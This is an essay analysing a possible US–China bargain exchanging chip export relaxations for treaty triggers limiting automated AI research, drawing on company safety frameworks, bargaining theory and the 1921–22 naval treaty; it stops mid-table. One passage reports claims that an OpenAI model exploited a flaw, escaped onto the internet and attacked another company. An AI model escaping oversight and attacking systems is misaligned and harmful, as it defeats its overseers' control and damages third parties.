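# Trading chip export controls for limits on automated AI research

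## What would be exchanged: research triggers and access to chips

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems. The United States is ahead, partly because its companies have more computing power, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to stay ahead. Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to do some of the work of building AI systems, and the leading American companies have written into their safety policies the points at which they think this becomes dangerous. The two countries could make a bargain in which China gets easier access to chips and, in return, either China alone or both countries accept limits on automated AI research.

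No government is publicly offering this exchange. The nearest idea under public debate is "chips for safety", which Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes as a deal in which Washington eases its controls on advanced AI chips and Beijing commits to stronger AI safety measures. Singer would reject such a deal, but other analysts would at least consider it. "Stronger safety measures" could mean many things, from testing models before release to guarding them better against theft. A limit on automated research is a narrower promise and would probably require Beijing to give up more, so the arguments about chips for safety only partly apply.

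### Automated AI research, and why a state might limit it

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. That work includes writing the code that trains a model, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Automating it differs from automating accounting, for example, because it produces better AI, which may then do the next round of research faster. Nobody knows how strong this feedback loop would be.

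OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, warns that automated AI research could create new capabilities and risks faster than the people in charge can find and contain them, including the risk of losing control of the system itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a geopolitical concern. It lists AI research with energy, robotics and weapons development as fields in which automation could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and argues that automating AI research alone could very quickly lead to automation in the other fields.

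Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, warns that someone with unrestricted access to a fully automated AI researcher could quickly develop far more powerful systems, given "adequate computational resources". That condition matters here because automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. A state that sells chips in exchange for limits on automated research would therefore be supplying one of the main inputs to the activity it wants to limit.

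Anthropic's history partly explains why an exchange like this would need governments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that the company's earlier policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless from what it recommends to the whole industry, and its commitments on the recommendations depend on its confidence that relevant competitors are doing the same. The same reasoning, applied to states, is the ordinary case for a treaty.

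### Triggers, tight and loose

A trigger is an agreed sign of AI research automation that, once observed, obliges the parties to act, for example by reporting, pausing or admitting inspectors. It specifies what is measured, what level counts, and what the parties must then do. The parties meet a tight trigger early, at a low level of automation, and a loose one late. The best available wordings come from the company policies, which bind only the companies that wrote them.

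OpenAI has one of each. Its "High" threshold for self-improvement makes a reasonable tight trigger. A model reaches it when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then bring its security up to a stated standard.

The "Critical" threshold is the looser one. A model meets it by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or by producing a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to its model o3, which would have to happen in about four weeks. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The second test registers late, because the faster pace has to last for months before anyone can say that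 the threshold has been met. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would already amount to fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate.

The tight trigger has already been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding from November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, the first model released outside the company to do so. A treaty that adopted this wording now would trigger the United States' obligation immediately. Negotiators who want a trigger that has not yet been met would have to set it somewhere in the wide gap between High and Critical.

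Anthropic had a threshold in that region for a while. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into an early level, where models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a later one, where they caused a dramatic acceleration. The 2026 policy has a single threshold, which models reach if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

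Anthropic uses "double" to mean two years of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much compute (processing power for training and running AI) and their methods become 3 times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold in this example is an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than twice 9, or 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold, since twice the input need not give twice the progress. The normal rate is also a matter of judgement. It has to be both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. Anthropic accepts that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible.

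Google has a similar pair of thresholds, but with different duties attached. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" when its use in AI development has sped up progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches "automation level 1" when it can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google responds to the first level with stronger protection against theft of the model, and to the second with still stronger protection, which Google says the whole field would have to adopt. It also requires a review of the remaining risk before it releases such a model or puts it to high-risk internal use, but further development does not have to wait for that review.

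For roughly the same event, full automation, OpenAI's policy calls for a halt and Google's calls for stronger security. The threshold for a trigger and the duty it imposes are separate choices. A low threshold that only requires a state to report could burden it much less than a high threshold that requires it to stop.

Even a required halt can be less strict than it sounds. OpenAI also requires a halt at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and both GPT-6.2 models meet that threshold in the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI still released them, with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. This is consistent with the text, which requires a halt only until suitable safeguards exist and lets OpenAI judge when they do. Two rival states would be unlikely to trust each other with that judgement.

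### What the export controls cover

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods and services to named countries, or require a licence for it. The American controls that matter for AI cover four things.

The first is the chips themselves, above all the processors that Nvidia designs for training and running large models. Chips above a set performance limit need an export licence, and the limit changes with policy. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful processors, but as of May, according to the news site Domino Theory, it had not agreed to loosen controls on more advanced designs such as the B30A.

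High-bandwidth memory is less well known than the processor but nearly as important. It is stacked beside the processor and supplies it with data, and without it a fast processor sits idle much of the time. Two South Korean companies and one American company make almost all of it, so controls on memory also hold back the AI chips that China designs itself.

Export controls also cover the equipment used to make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and a few American and Japanese firms make other essential tools. The United States therefore needs its allies' cooperation to make these controls work, and would probably need it again in any deal that eased the controls.

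The scheme doesn't fit remote computing well, because a Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any chips. US policymakers have argued for years about how far rules written for shipments should cover such rentals.

"Easier access to chips" can describe offers of very different value. A shipment of processors adds a known amount of computing power that becomes outdated, while chipmaking machines let the buyer keep producing processors even after the deal collapses. The usual measure of what the leading state gives up is its compute lead, meaning its advantage over its rival in processing power, counted in chips or in equivalents of a specific chip model.

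### Two versions of the bargain

Issue linkage means negotiating two separate matters together, so that agreement on one depends on agreement on the other. Chips and research limits can be linked in two ways. In the table, the leading state is the one with more compute and stronger models (today the United States), and the trailing state is the one behind it (today China).

| | Limits as the price of chips | Chips as the price of limits |
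|---|---|---|
| Trailing state gives | Tight triggers on its own automated research | Its consent to shared limits |
| Leading state gives | Easier access to advanced chips | Part of its compute lead, and some of its own freedom to automate research |
| Whom the limits bind | The trailing state, and the leading state only if the deal says so | Both |
| What the trailing state fears | The chips stop coming once it has accepted the limits, while its rival automates freely | The leading state automates in secret, or the limits fix the present ranking in place |
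| What the leading state fears | The chips power research that the trigger fails to catch | It has to stop first, while a better-supplied rival catches up |

The two versions could produce nearly the same treaty, but they differ in who wants the limits. In the first, the trailing state wants chips and accepts limits to get them. In the second, the leading state is worried enough about automated research to accept limits itself, and it offers chips because a rival that is behind has less reason to stop at its current level.

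Much depends on whose models trigger the duty to stop. If each state must stop only when its own models reach the agreed level, the leading state stops first and the trailing state may go on automating until it catches up. If the first model to reach the level in either country obliges both to stop, the trailing state has to stop while it is still behind, and it will want a lot of chips in return. Tightening the trigger makes either problem arise sooner.

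### Chips now, restraint later

Chips are physical goods. A seller can ship ten thousand processors this quarter, and both sides can count them, though smuggling and rentals make the count less accurate and different chips have to be converted into a common unit. Delivery is also hard to undo, because if the deal fails, the seller can withhold the next shipment but the buyer keeps the chips it already has.

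A trigger is a promise about an event that may be years away, and the parties may disagree about what it means when the event occurs. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (July 2026) reported a similar dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. Wildeford said OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked if that did not count as Critical. The article also gave the opposing interpretation, that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system.

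In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By mid-August it was rewriting the framework itself, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model it had classified at that level. All this happened within one country, over a text that one company had written for itself. Two governments with a military rivalry would have much stronger reasons to interpret the wording in their own favour.

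Thresholds for automated research are probably harder to settle than the one for cybersecurity, because a speed-up in research happens inside the company and shows mostly in its internal records, whereas an intrusion leaves evidence on somebody else's computers. Google, for example, plans to use information about its own progress to judge whether it is near these levels. There has been little outside checking. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay of May 2026, notes that outside bodies had evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defines what would make a research agent "superhuman", given that models already beat people at some narrow tasks.

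The leading state would therefore hand over chips early, with no way to recall them, in exchange for limits on research that come later and that it may have to argue about. The trailing state also faces a risk, because chips wear out and become outdated, so it needs a steady supply, which a later administration in the leading state can cut off with a new rule.

### Where evidence can come from

Nobody has tried this exchange, so all the evidence is indirect, and some of it is more reliable than the rest. Bargaining theory predicts when linking two issues helps and when the deal fails, given assumptions about what each side wants. Past arms control agreements, and deals that gave a country technology in return for restraint, show what governments did when the stakes were real, though the cases are few and warheads are easier to count than research. Trade talks are numerous enough for statistical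 analysis, but their stakes are lower. Measurements of the compute lead give a rough estimate of what a chip concession is worth. The closest evidence is the American and Chinese record since 2024, which shows what each government has asked for and given up in dealings over chips. Public statements are less reliable, since a government that hopes to get a lot for a concession has reason to call it unthinkable. Draft agreements can at least show whether anyone can write a trigger that both sides would interpret the same way.

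## Bargaining theory: when linking two issues helps and when the deal unravels

Two governments may agree to trade chip sales for research limits even if one would refuse the limits alone and the other would refuse the sales alone. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) explains this with the economics of exchange. Each side gives way on the issue that matters less to it and gains on the one that matters more. Tollison and Willett contrasted this with leverage, where a country uses its strength in one area to extract something in another. They thought leverage lay behind most of the well-publicised linkage proposals of their day.

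*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) describes how President Nixon used leverage between 1969 and 1972 to get Japan to limit its textile exports, by tying the matter to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied. Washington could use export controls in the same way, withholding chips until Beijing gives in. It could also offer a trade, selling chips because it values Beijing's restraint more than what it gives up by selling them. The treaty might read the same in both cases, but a state that signs under pressure will probably look harder for a way out.

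### What each side gains from the package

In this invented example of the exchange, the numbers measure each side's gain or loss compared with no deal, which counts as zero.

| | Leading state | Trailing state |
|---|---|---|
| Tight trigger | +6 | −4 |
| Chip concession | −3 | +7 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

The trailing state would veto the trigger if it were proposed alone, and the leading state would veto the chip concession if it were proposed alone. Combining the two leaves each side better off by 3.

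If the leading state loses 8 from the concession instead of 3, perhaps because its officials decide that the chips would go into weapons research, the package is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to it. It therefore refuses, even though the trailing state would still gain 3.

A smaller sale might rescue the deal. If losses and gains shrink in proportion, the leading state loses 5.33 and the trailing state gains 4.67 from a concession two-thirds the size, which leaves each of them 0.67 ahead from the deal as a whole. The trailing state needs at least four-sevenths of the original concession to make up for its own loss of 4, so no size of sale works if the leading state would lose more than 10.5 from the full concession. A smaller sale also requires goods that can be divided, such as a shipment of processors rather than a single chipmaking machine.

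The leading state also has more than one decision-maker. In Musgrave's model, a president proposes a package that both Congress and a foreign government can veto, Congress by rejecting a treaty or withholding money. Two deadlocked issues can pass together if each of these players gains enough on one to make up for its loss on the other. If the president puts the loss from a chip concession at 3 but Congress puts it at 8, there may still be no deal.

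Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding issues can create a zone of possible agreement, meaning a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy one. Suppose the two governments are ready to sign a modest agreement to report AI accidents to each other, worth 1 to each. If Beijing insists on adding the chip concession at its original value of −3 to Washington, the package is worth −2 to Washington, and both governments lose the reporting agreement. Small safety agreements are at risk from linkage because they might pass unnoticed on their own but would attract a lot of opposition once chips were involved.

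A package also takes more work to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that Tollison and Willett stressed this problem, as did Sebenius. With chips, the extra work could be considerable, since the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment would probably have to agree too. Whether linkage helps on balance is partly an empirical question. Davis has tested it on farm trade, and Poast (2012) tested it on military alliances in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*

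### Enforcing two promises together

No court would enforce this agreement, so it will hold only if each state expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Theorists usually model this as a repeated game in which the parties face the same choice each round and cooperation ends for good once one cheats.

Let *c* be what cooperation is worth to a state in each round, and *g* what it gains by cheating once. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. A state that cheats gives up *c* in every later round. Seen from today, those losses add up to δ*c* + δ²*c* + δ³*c* and so on, which comes to δ*c*/(1 − δ). An issue therefore holds on its own if

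*g* ≤ δ*c*/(1 − δ).

In an example with invented values, δ = 0.8, so future losses amount to 4 times *c*. On issue A, cheating gains 10 and cooperation is worth 2 a round. The future loss is only 8, so the state cheats. On issue B, cheating gains 4 and cooperation is worth 3 a round. The future loss is 12, so the state keeps its word. If the two issues are linked, so that cheating on either ends cooperation on both, a state that cheats on both gains 14 and loses 4 × 5 = 20. Cooperation then holds on both issues, because issue B's surplus of 8 more than covers issue A's shortfall of 2.

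Linking issues in this way moves spare enforcement from one issue to another, but it can't create any. If cooperation can't be sustained on either issue alone at a given discount factor δ, linking them won't sustain it at that δ either.

Research limits look like issue A, because a state could gain a lot by secretly automating research. A steady supply of chips could serve as issue B for the trailing state, which would lose something valuable every round if it were caught. The chip supply does much less to restrain the leading state. In the payoff example, the chip concession lowers the leading state's payoff by 3, so the leading state would regain that 3 if the deal collapsed and shipments stopped. The trailing state can threaten to resume its own automated research, but it can't punish its supplier by refusing chips. For the limits to bind both sides, the leading state needs another reason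 to comply, such as chip revenue it would miss or another export it needs from its rival.

McGinnis in 1986 and Lohmann in 1997 modelled linkage with repeated games like this one. Musgrave objects that in such games both sides are always worse off when they fail to cooperate, whereas in many negotiations failure only means the status quo continues. This concern applies to the chip case, because a government that is fairly content with today's controls and today's research race has a small *c*, and a threat to return to them won't restrain it much.

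Pooling also allows trouble on one issue to bring down both. Suppose a technical advance raises the gain from cheating on issue A from 10 to 17. Cheating on both now gains 21, which exceeds the penalty of 20, so cooperation on issue B collapses too, although it would have held by itself.

The linked deal can unravel even if nobody has cheated. Suppose that in every round there is a 10 per cent chance that the parties disagree about what the trigger means and the agreement ends. Because the next round may never come, it is worth less to them, and the effective δ drops from 0.8 to 0.72. Future losses then fall from 20 to about 12.9, so they no longer outweigh the gain of 14. A 10 per cent chance per round does not look high for two rival governments, given how quickly people disagreed over whether an OpenAI model had crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

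A high δ makes promises easier to enforce but can make them harder to agree on. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have more reason to hold out for better terms when they expect to live with an agreement for a long time. The side that loses less by waiting can hold out longer, and neither side knows for certain which side that is.

### How chips change the next negotiation

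So far we have assumed that the two states' strength doesn't change. But a chip sale gives the buyer more compute, and so perhaps more bargaining power in the next negotiation. This is the main theoretical objection to the exchange.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled the general problem using territory. In each round, one state proposes a division of the land, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much land it held in the previous round, so giving up land today weakens a state tomorrow. Fearon proved that the second state still accepts the first demand, provided that small transfers of land change the chance of winning only slightly. The proposer demands just enough to leave its rival indifferent between accepting and fighting, then demands more in the next round, a strategy Fearon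 calls "salami tactics".

The concession in each round can be very small. In Fearon's simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Suppose that holding all the land for one round is worth 1, the cost of war is 2, and δ = 0.9. If land had no effect on military power, the proposer could take an extra fifth of it at once and would then stop. Because land does affect power, the other state resists harder, and the proposer gets only a fiftieth in each round. It needs ten rounds to gain the same fifth, but it keeps taking land after that.

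Small sales could therefore add up to a large loss for a chip seller. Refusing any single shipment may not be worth a breakdown in relations, but each sale makes the next demand slightly harder to refuse.

Whether the slicing stops depends on how strongly resources affect power. If extra land does little to improve a state's odds in a war when the two states are near parity, concessions lead to a stable and roughly equal division. If it improves them a lot, the state that starts out weaker loses nearly everything. AI could fit either case, depending on whether the feedback loop in automated research is strong enough to turn a small advantage in compute into a large one. Without knowing which case applies, a government can't use Fearon's model to tell how dangerous a chip concession would be.

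If a chip deal broke down, the result would probably be a return to strict controls and unrestricted research rather than war. The logic of bargaining models of war may still apply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats war, sanctions and counter-arming as equivalent in its model, because each is a costly way to preserve one state's power relative to another's.

Fearon's peaceful result fails when a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as when an army gains the far bank of a river. The state that would gain the advantage can't credibly promise not to use it, so the other may prefer to fight before conceding anything. In a chip deal, the jump might come from a shipment that makes fully automated research practical, or from machines that let the buyer make its own advanced chips.

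Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large such a shift has to be for bargaining to break down. If both states are patient enough, it breaks down when the rising state's chance of prevailing is about to increase by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of everything at stake that a conflict would destroy. The threshold is 25 percentage points (0.2/0.8) if conflict would destroy 20 per cent, and about 5 points if it would destroy 5 per cent.

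Avoiding a conflict preserves what the conflict would have destroyed, and the rising state can use that saving to compensate the declining one. When the coming shift in power is larger than the saving, the rising state cannot credibly promise enough compensation. A return to export controls would destroy much less than a war would, so a smaller shift in power may be enough to break a chip deal.

In Powell's account, the state that breaks its promise is the one that was weak at first. It appeases a stronger rival with concessions spread over several rounds, grows stronger in the meantime, and then withholds the remaining concessions. The trailing state could be in the same position if it receives chips now in return for limiting its research later, since the chips would strengthen it just as the limits were due to begin. The leading state would foresee this and might not sell. The leading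 state could also be the one to break the deal. If its research speeds up sharply before the trigger applies, it may decide it no longer needs its rival's cooperation and stop supplying chips.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) offers a partial answer. When a coming shift in power is the problem, the rising state can bargain over the shift itself by giving up some of the capabilities that would make it stronger. Chadefaux proved that, in a two-round model with full information, war never occurs if states can trade such capabilities freely, however large or fast the shift would have been. A research trigger is a concession of this kind, because the chips raise the trailing state's power and the trigger restricts one of their most dangerous uses.

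Chadefaux's proof assumes that objects which bring power, such as cannons, bring no other benefit. Chips also bring income, because the same processors that run military software or automate research can serve customers. A state therefore can't give up the power they bring without also giving up some of the income. Chadefaux lists this kind of entanglement among the reasons bargaining over power can fail, along with domestic politics, third parties and differences in how much the two states value the future.

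The trigger must also keep working after the chips arrive, or it won't restrain the buyer. In Chadefaux's model, a state hands over capabilities today and is weaker from then on. But a state that promises to stop its research later still has the researchers, models and chips if it changes its mind.

### Paying in tranches

The seller can reduce this risk by delivering in installments, releasing each one only after the trailing state has taken a step to comply. That state then has something left to lose, at least until the deliveries end.

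Suppose, in another invented example, that the trailing state would gain 3 by cheating. Each tranche is worth 1 to it, one arrives per round starting with the next, and δ is 0.9. With three tranches left, it would lose 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 by cheating, which is less than 3, so it cheats. With four left, it would lose 3.10, so it complies.

The promise of chips therefore stops being enough to secure compliance before the chips run out. The trailing state complies while four tranches remain, receives one, and then has only three left to lose. If the leading state expects cheating then, it may prefer to withhold the fourth-last tranche. But if the trailing state expects this, it has no reason to comply while waiting for that tranche. The same reasoning can apply to each earlier tranche, back to the start of the deal. Real governments may not reason so far ahead, but both would know that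 the last year of a fixed programme was the dangerous one.

Enlarging the last tranche only delays the incentive to cheat. A final tranche worth 3.4 would deter cheating until it arrived, because 0.9 × 3.4 is just over 3. After that, the trailing state would have the chips and no further tranche to wait for.

A supply with no end date avoids this. One tranche per round, forever, is worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 to the trailing state, three times what it would gain by cheating. The threat to stop is just as strong in the fiftieth round as in the first. Even tranches worth a third as much would be worth 3 in total, just enough to deter cheating. This favours licences that the seller keeps renewing over a single large sale, if the seller can convince its customer that the renewals will come.

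Yet the chips may also raise the gain from cheating, since they could power the forbidden research. Suppose the gain starts at 3 and each delivered tranche adds 0.5. After twelve tranches it reaches 9, equal to the value of all future supply, and after the thirteenth, cheating is worth more. But if chips are useful for only five rounds, the buyer never has more than five useful tranches at once, so the gain levels off at 5.5 and the threat to stop supply still deters cheating.

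Home production has the opposite effect. If Chinese factories improve until an imported tranche is worth only 0.3, an endless supply of tranches is worth 2.7, and a gain of 3 is enough to make cheating worthwhile. The seller's threat may therefore stop deterring cheating even if the seller has kept all its promises. Supplying chipmaking machines would make this happen sooner, so they are a much worse thing to offer than processors for a seller that wants to keep its leverage.

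Snapback, a clause that restores the old restrictions after a breach, works like stopping the tranches and also affects only future deliveries. The trailing state worries that the leading state might accept a round of restraint and then claim a breach to withhold the delivery promised in return. Small, frequent tranches limit what either side can lose in one round, but they create more opportunities for disputes.

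### What an offer gives away

Everything so far assumes that the parties know what the deal is worth to each other. In practice they have to guess, partly from each other's offers. Morrow argued in 1992 that a state that tries to link two issues may signal weakness as well as a willingness to compromise, and that this can make compromise harder (recounted in Trager 2010, *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*).

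If the leading state offers chips first in the payoff example, it reveals that the trigger is worth more to it than the 3 it loses by giving them up. The trailing state may then hold out for more, and could demand nearly twice as many chips before the leading state's gain of 6 was used up. If the trailing state offers first, it reveals how badly it needs the chips, and the leading state can ask for a tighter trigger or more inspections.

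Morrow's argument would help explain why neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered the exchange. But they would also be silent if neither wanted it, so their silence is weak evidence for the theory. Private talks, or a proposal from outside both governments, would let each side explore the idea without admitting that it wants the deal.

Trager's own model suggests that raising two issues can help. A state bargaining over one issue can always claim that it will never give way, and its rival has no reason to believe the claim. With two issues, the state can admit that one matters less, which makes its claim about the other more believable.

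In Trager's worked example, a rival initially sees a 60 per cent chance that a state would fight over the first issue, and a 36 per cent chance that it would fight unless it got its way on both issues. If the state declares that only the first issue is worth fighting for, the rival becomes certain that the state would fight over it. If the state declares that both issues are worth fighting for, the rival's 36 per cent estimate rises to 69 per cent.

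American negotiators could use this by offering to discuss older processors but refusing ever to discuss chipmaking machines. Giving ground on the processors would make the refusal on machines more credible. This answers only part of Morrow's objection, because it helps the other side learn what Washington will not sell but does not hide how much Washington wants the trigger.

Morgan (1990) used a spatial model of crisis bargaining, which represents each side's preferred outcomes as points, to identify the settlements both would accept. Morgan found the existing explanations for failed linkages inadequate and argued that a linkage's success depends on the characteristics of the issues and the disputants.

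The close connection between the two issues is a problem in the chip case. A state with more chips could do more automated research, so it gives up more when it agrees to stop. The payoff example leaves this out, adding the value of the chips to the cost of the trigger as though neither affected the other. If the chips raise the trailing state's cost of accepting the trigger from 4 to 8, it gains 7 from the chips, loses 8 from the trigger and turns down the package. The leading state may value the trigger more for the same reason, but that doesn't make the trailing state better off. Musgrave's model also assumes that the linked issues are independent, as textiles and Okinawa more or less were.

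Linking two issues works best when the two sides rank them differently, so that each gives up what it values less. If both governments come to believe that advanced AI will decide their rivalry, they may rank compute and research freedom equally high, which would leave them little to trade.

### Inspections that reveal too much

The threat to stop supplies deters cheating only if somebody notices the cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can show that it is complying by giving its rival enough access, but that arms control is rare mainly because such access can also threaten the state's security. In their model, one state may arm secretly and the other may monitor it. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or it can admit inspectors. Inspectors are more likely to find forbidden weapons, but they may also learn things that would help their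 own side in a war or an arms race.

Under an agreement with inspections, the inspectors must therefore see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep to the deal. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected government can safely allow, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections carried no risk of exploitation, some level of monitoring could always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

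Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and the remaining suspicion contributed to the 2003 war.

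A chip deal increases the reward for compliance, so inspectors don't need to catch every breach. The trailing state in the earlier example would gain 3 by cheating. If it would lose an endless supply of chips worth 9 when caught, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter it. If only four tranches remain, worth 3.10, the chance of detection has to be about 97 per cent. Continuing supply could therefore allow less intrusive inspections as well as make the promise last longer.

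The research itself is hard to inspect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a simpler agreement, under which the United States and China would declare and monitor any training run above a set amount of compute. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, which makes them easier to detect. But to check a declaration, inspectors might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, which sites support military work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

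A trigger based on automated research would probably require more access than one based on large training runs. A large training run can be detected from its demand for chips and electricity, but the evidence of automated research is mainly in a company's code, logs and staffing, which are among its most valuable secrets. The seller can count most of the chips it ships, but it would have to inspect its rival's laboratories to check that the rival is limiting automated research as agreed.

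A tight trigger makes monitoring easier in one way and harder in another. Coe and Vaynman note that monitoring has to be better when a state could cheat quickly and with decisive results. If research stops at a low level of automation, a state that cheats would need longer to get decisive results, so inspectors would have more time to notice. But low-level automation looks a lot like ordinary software development, and Coe and Vaynman expect more intrusive inspections when a forbidden activity resembles a permitted one.

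Better technology may not resolve the conflict. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools which help verify an agreement can also improve espionage, so easier monitoring does not always make arms control easier. Daley thinks AI could make this worse, since an inspecting state could combine harmless-looking compliance records with satellite images, hiring data and publications, and could analyse stored records again later with stronger systems. Daley proposes monitoring that confirms compliance, discloses as little else as possible, and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected. Daley acknowledges that whether this would work against a hostile government is still conjecture.

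Even a perfect monitoring system would work only if both governments wanted it. Daley points out that if a large enough lead in AI could become permanent and decisive, the leading state would have no incentive to take part. Chips would not give it one, because the leading state is the one supplying them in this bargain.

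## Arms control cases: limits tied to other concessions

The United States has given up a military advantage in a negotiated package before. In 1921 it was building a battle fleet that Britain and Japan could match only at great cost, and it offered to stop if they would limit theirs. Half a century later it traded most of a planned missile defence system for a freeze on Soviet missiles. In other cases the American or Soviet government tied arms control or trade to less closely related issues, such as Vietnam or emigration, and usually gained less.

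### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that were then the main measure of naval strength. The American programme, which dated from 1916, was the largest. President Harding's administration wanted to stop the race without falling behind. It also wanted to end Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan and get the other powers to endorse equal access to trade in China. Britain was heavily in debt to American lenders and feared dropping to third place in naval strength. Japan's government was short of money too, but its navy insisted on at least 70 per cent of American strength in capital ships.

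Sadao Asada explains that figure in an essay collection, *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994). Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would have to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. At a ratio of 70 to 100, the American fleet would be 43 per cent stronger than Japan's, which was too little, but at 60 to 100 it would be 67 per cent stronger. The American navy's estimate was much the same, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, so the ten percentage points mattered a lot to both navies.

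Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference by proposing that the three powers abandon their building programmes, scrap some older ships and fix their fleets at a ratio of 10:10:6, with Japan at 6. The United States and Japan then disagreed about the existing ratio. Hughes told the American ambassador in Tokyo, in a telegram the State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that Japan was closer to 5 than 6 if unfinished ships were counted in proportion to the work done on them. The Japanese delegation put Japan's existing strength at 70.5 to America's 100. Two governments comparing their stocks of chips could similarly disagree about how to count chips on order and how much to discount old ones.

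The Japanese delegation was divided. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, its chief naval expert, would not accept a ratio below 70 per cent. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, believed that a continued race would ruin Japan. He worried more about American bases in the Philippines and Guam than about the exact ratio.

Tomosaburo proposed linking limits on ships to limits on bases. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record, reproduces parts of the original minutes. On 2 December 1921 Tomosaburo told Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour that he did not know how he could justify 60 per cent to the Japanese public. He said it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications or naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and that Japan would accept the same restriction on islands of its own. Hughes replied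 that he could consider this only if Japan accepted the whole American naval proposal and a new treaty on the Pacific.

Hughes had suggested a different design the day before, as a personal idea. Either country could fortify its islands, but it would have to notify the other, which could then end the entire naval agreement. Fortification would have been a trigger, much like those discussed for AI research, and the penalty would have been a naval arms race. The final treaty used a simple prohibition instead.

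American negotiators also knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. According to the U.S. Army, codebreakers had read the Japanese government's instructions to its ambassadors before the conference. Linking the issues may therefore have revealed little new about Japan's position.

#### What they signed and what it cost

The Five-Power Treaty of February 1922, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers. France and Italy also signed, with smaller allowances than the other three powers. Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases on American, British and Japanese islands across much of the Pacific. The freeze excluded Hawaii and also Singapore, which lay west of the boundary for British territory. A separate Four-Power Treaty replaced the Anglo-Japanese Alliance with a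 promise to consult, and a Nine-Power Treaty covered China.

Later that year Leo Amery, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament how many useful capital ships the three main powers would have with and without the treaty. The table combines his figures (Hansard, 1922) with the treaty's long-term tonnage limits.

| | Ships without the treaty | Ships with the treaty | Tonnage limit |
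|---|---|---|---|
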